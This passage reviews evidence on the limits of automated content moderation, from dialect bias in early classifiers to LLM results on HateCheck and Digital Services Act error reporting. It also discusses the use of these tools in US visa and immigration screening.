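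Llansó co-wrote *Do You See What I See?*, CDT's 2021 sequel on images, video and audio. Alongside familiar problems with data and context, the sequel gave more weight to two that the 2017 paper had not listed among its five limits: the difficulty of measuring a tool's performance and of explaining its decisions. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the sequel and New America's study in its 2022 report to Congress on using AI against online harms, so some of the 2017 argument reached the commission indirectly.

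### Screening immigrants' posts in 2025

Seven years after ICE had failed to find a suitable product, the US government was using AI to analyse the posts of people it might deport. *CDT Takes on Viewpoint-based Immigration Enforcement & Other Attacks on Free Speech* (2025), an April newsletter from the Center for Democracy & Technology, reported that the State Department's "catch and revoke" programme monitors visa holders with AI to find those who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and cancel their visas. USCIS, which had found little in its pilots, announced plans to screen social media when deciding millions of cases. It also said that it was searching foreign students' accounts for speech that might be grounds for revoking their legal status.

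Officials had long argued that this kind of screening might prevent attacks. Sharma recounts that senators asked DHS for "social media background checks" after investigators reported signs of extremism in the San Bernardino attackers' online profiles. The stated aim was narrower in 2025 than in 2017, and support for a named terrorist group is easier to define than a positive contribution to society. But software still has to infer that support from what people write, and a student who condemns the bombing of Gaza, quotes a Hamas statement to criticise it, or shares a news report may use many of the same words as a supporter.

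CDT's newsletter doesn't say whether an officer reads the flagged posts before the State Department cancels a visa, and it gives no error rate.

Kate Ruane of CDT told Newsweek that automated tools were "error-prone" and would certainly misclassify some applicants' views as violent, terroristic or antisemitic, even by the administration's own broad definitions. Her point summarizes the 2017 report's argument, though the newsletter doesn't mention the report. She also argued that governments shouldn't start using the technology this way at all, because reasonable uses lead so easily to unconstitutional ones.

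In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. He objected to punishing people for lawful political opinions, so even software that identified those opinions perfectly would not have resolved his objection.

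## Later evidence on the five limits, from early classifiers to large language models

Since 2017, researchers have tested the report's claims on bigger classifiers and on large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text and can sort posts by following written instructions. Results from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, because developers have since improved or replaced the tools tested.

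### African American English

Blodgett and O'Connor showed in 2017 that software often failed to recognise African American English as English, but they left open whether moderation tools would wrongly flag it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech data sets. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on this data labelled tweets in African American English, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as others.

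Because a higher rate of flags might reflect a real difference in what people were tweeting, Sap and colleagues tested the labelling itself by telling some coders a tweet's likely dialect. Those coders were significantly less likely than the others to call a tweet in African American English offensive. Since the wording hadn't changed, the extra "offensive" labels must have come from how coders read the dialect.

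Other early studies had similar results. In 2019 Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in tweets written in African American English. In 2021 Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective, the Google and Jigsaw tool, rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

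In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an older classifier that is still around, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. The practical effect may be smaller than this ratio suggests, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.09 is also a factor of 1.8, and no sensible threshold would flag a post with either score.

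The evidence for LLMs is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with downloadable weights all favoured standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score an LLM's possible answers during training and so shape its behaviour. On average, the reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American English, and they often scored those texts below versions in mainstream white English.

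So models still treat the dialect differently, but neither study asked them to moderate anything.

### HateCheck and its successors

Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to find weaknesses that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. It consists of 3,728 short English test cases sorted into 29 kinds, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Many cases come from templates like "I have so much disdain for these ___", which the researchers completed with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

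The classifiers of 2021 did badly on several kinds of content. Wang and Song (2026) report in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that those built on BERT, a 2018 Google language model, made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

Early LLMs still often misclassified posts that quoted hate speech, as the word-weight classifier did in the refugee example. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three LLMs, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of the posts that quoted hate speech to oppose it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama-3 also flagged 71% of cases in which people used a reclaimed slur about their own group.

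Newer models do far better. In September 2026 Wang and Song tested four LLMs from Chinese companies on HateCheck. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful posts and the share of non-hateful posts classified correctly, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. The lowest scorer, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 posts (16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it.

These scores overstate how well the models would do on real posts, because the test cases are short and meant to be unambiguous, and so leave out most of the posts that coders disagree about. If only 1% of posts were the kind a tool looks for, and it classified 96% of both those and all other posts correctly, about four in five of its flags would still be mistakes.

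Some of the remaining errors also reflect disagreement over what counts as hateful. All four models failed on the same 26 cases, and 24 of those involved abuse of individuals or of people outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels this non-hateful because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. A platform that also bans harassment might want it flagged.

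### What a written policy changes

A 2017 classifier learned the platform's rule only through the coders' labels. An LLM can take the policy and the post together as input and return a decision, often with a reason. Its general training gives it some ability to relate the words in a sentence to one another, so it can often distinguish an insult from a report of one. If the platform changes whether refugees count as a protected group, it can edit a sentence of the policy instead of paying people to relabel thousands of posts.

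This eases the problem of vague categories, because somebody has to write the category down. It also reduces reliance on labelled posts from one platform or topic. Disagreement between coders no longer has to enter the training labels, although developers still need human labels to test the results.

Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, pointed out that whether a word is a slur or a reclaimed term depends on who is speaking, which the text often doesn't reveal. An LLM given only the post has no more context than a classifier given the same post.

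A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Wang and Song compared each model's errors across HateCheck's seven groups, using the 421 templates that differ only in the group named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

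The researchers then gave the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition had a larger effect on the results for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and for 13 new misses, the reason given in its output was that immigrants weren't on the list.

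The platform in the refugee example had to decide whether its rule covered refugees. With an LLM, whoever writes the definition may decide this by accidentally leaving out a word. An outsider can at least read the definition and notice the omission, which is much harder with a table of word weights. The result for women is more worrying because the policy was correct and two of the models still applied it unevenly.

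### Languages other than English

CDT returned to language in *Lost in Translation* (2023), by Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia. Companies were by then promoting multilingual models, which are trained on many languages and are supposed to apply what they learn from English to languages with less text online. Nicholas and Bhatia doubted that this would work well enough for moderation. English dominates the training text, and much of the text in smaller languages is of poor quality, including bad machine translations. A model may also carry over assumptions from English that don't fit other languages. Developers often miss these failures because they have few good tests in such languages and few speakers to write them.

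CDT then studied moderation by both people and software in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. In the Maghrebi study, moderators described having to judge posts in Arabic dialects they didn't speak well. Human review, the 2017 report's main safeguard, can therefore fail for the same reason as the software.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier project adapted HateCheck to eight languages and varieties used in Southeast Asia, with local experts and native speakers checking the sentences. Models were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, here out of 100. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, scored from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Models generally did worst on posts that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it.

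The choice of model mattered more than the language. In Tagalog, scores ran from 54 for Pangea, an open multilingual model whose original training had left out Tagalog, to 83 for o3. A small platform that picks a cheap model because the model's developers call it multilingual could get results far below the best scores. The study has no version in standard English, so it can't show how far the models' scores in these languages fall below their scores in English.

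It may also illustrate the first limit, poor performance on unfamiliar text. The researchers trained the open models further on existing sets of labelled posts and comments. One of them, Gemma, improved from 74 to 86 in Singlish, Singapore's variety of English, even though the training posts for Singlish came from general English-language data sets. In Mandarin it fell from 77 to 65. The researchers suspect that the Mandarin training posts had too little in common with the test sentences.

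### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

Tests on invented sentences can't show how often deployed software makes mistakes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. A standard template, first used in reports on the second half of 2025, includes accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them.

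Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first of these reports from eight large platforms. The overall figures are the companies' own:

| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 |
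| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

Most of these numbers look far better than the 70–80% accuracy in the studies available in 2017, but Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software missed nearly half of the prohibited content. This is possible because almost everything on Facebook is permitted. YouTube's recall would mean that its software caught about 15 in every 10,000 prohibited items, which may reflect how the company defined the measure more than how well the software worked.

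Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would mean an accuracy of at least about 90%, not 84%. Companies can also choose their own samples and methods, so ranking the platforms by this table would be a mistake.

The breakdown by language is even less complete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed eight platforms' reports in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026) and also found unequal priority for the EU's languages.

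An earlier report, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), does give a full set of figures by language, but for a different measure: the share of automated removals that the company later reversed. For January to June 2025, the share was 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese.

From CDT's argument, one would expect English to have the lowest rate, but 12 of the other 23 languages had lower ones. This doesn't refute the argument, because Italians may appeal more often than Slovenians or post different kinds of things, and the figures include images and video. Meta also cautions that some of the posts it restores were not removed by mistake, and that some mistaken removals are never reversed. The measure also leaves out prohibited posts that the software never removed, which might be the biggest problem in languages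 with poor tools.

A further weakness is that the DSA doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, note in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a company may therefore calculate it from complaints, and could then improve its score by granting fewer of them. They propose using the share of decisions reversed as a minimum error rate instead. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals as mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few users appealed. A regulator could compare that minimum with a target, but the DSA doesn't require companies to set one.

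Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million. The share of removals that were wrong is much larger.

Meta's removal counts may be better evidence of how well software handles context than its accuracy figures are. In the first half of 2025, software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU and 94% of its adult nudity removals, but only 49% of removals for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Meta still relied heavily on people for decisions that depend on who is speaking to whom, much as Duarte and colleagues had recommended.

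On evasion, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that, in tests, people could still get harmful text past widely used filters.

### Are human moderators any better?

Nearly all these tests measure software against human labels, and people make mistakes too. They disagree about hate speech so often that Fortuna and colleagues found it paradoxical to build a single "correct" answer from their labels. Research from 2022 found that labels also varied with coders' prejudices: those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If a model makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces, and spares them from reading abuse all day, it seems odd to insist on using people.

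Direct comparisons give this objection some support. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT and crowd workers label tweets and news articles for features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, measured against labels from trained research assistants. Wang and Song note that studies now often report LLMs matching or beating crowd workers on benchmarks.

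Crowd workers are a weak standard of comparison, though. While building the Southeast Asian tests, Ng and colleagues had native speakers with training in linguistics label sentences in four languages. Their accuracy was about 95–98%. The researchers then dropped the sentences on which these speakers disagreed, and o3's F1 scores on the rest were still only 80–89. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and careful annotators work under better conditions than tired moderators with seconds to spend on each post. Still, the comparison favours people who know the language, the reviewers a platform is most likely to lack.

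A model that does as well as the available moderators may be good enough for removing posts, provided users can appeal. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose content or accounts it had restricted on Facebook and Instagram. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU challenged through internal complaints, according to the European Commission. That total doesn't separate human decisions from automated ones.

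Some errors also remain after internal review. The independent bodies that hear disputes between users and platforms overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

A decision about somebody's visa or liberty is different from one about a post, even if the model is as accurate as an officer, because a wrongly refused applicant can't get the lost months back as easily as a user gets back a post. One model may also repeat the same mistake for every applicant who writes in a certain way, whereas officers differ from one another. Adding a second model may not help much. Wang and Song's four LLMs all failed together on 26 cases, compared with the roughly 3 they calculated would occur if the models' errors were independent.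 Sending an officer only the cases where the model is unsure would be risky, because MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its wrong answers.

The head-to-head tests also measure the wrong skill for immigration screening. They test judgments about whether a text fits a category, which trained readers can often agree on. Immigration officials want to know what the writer intends or will do, and no set of labelled posts includes that information.
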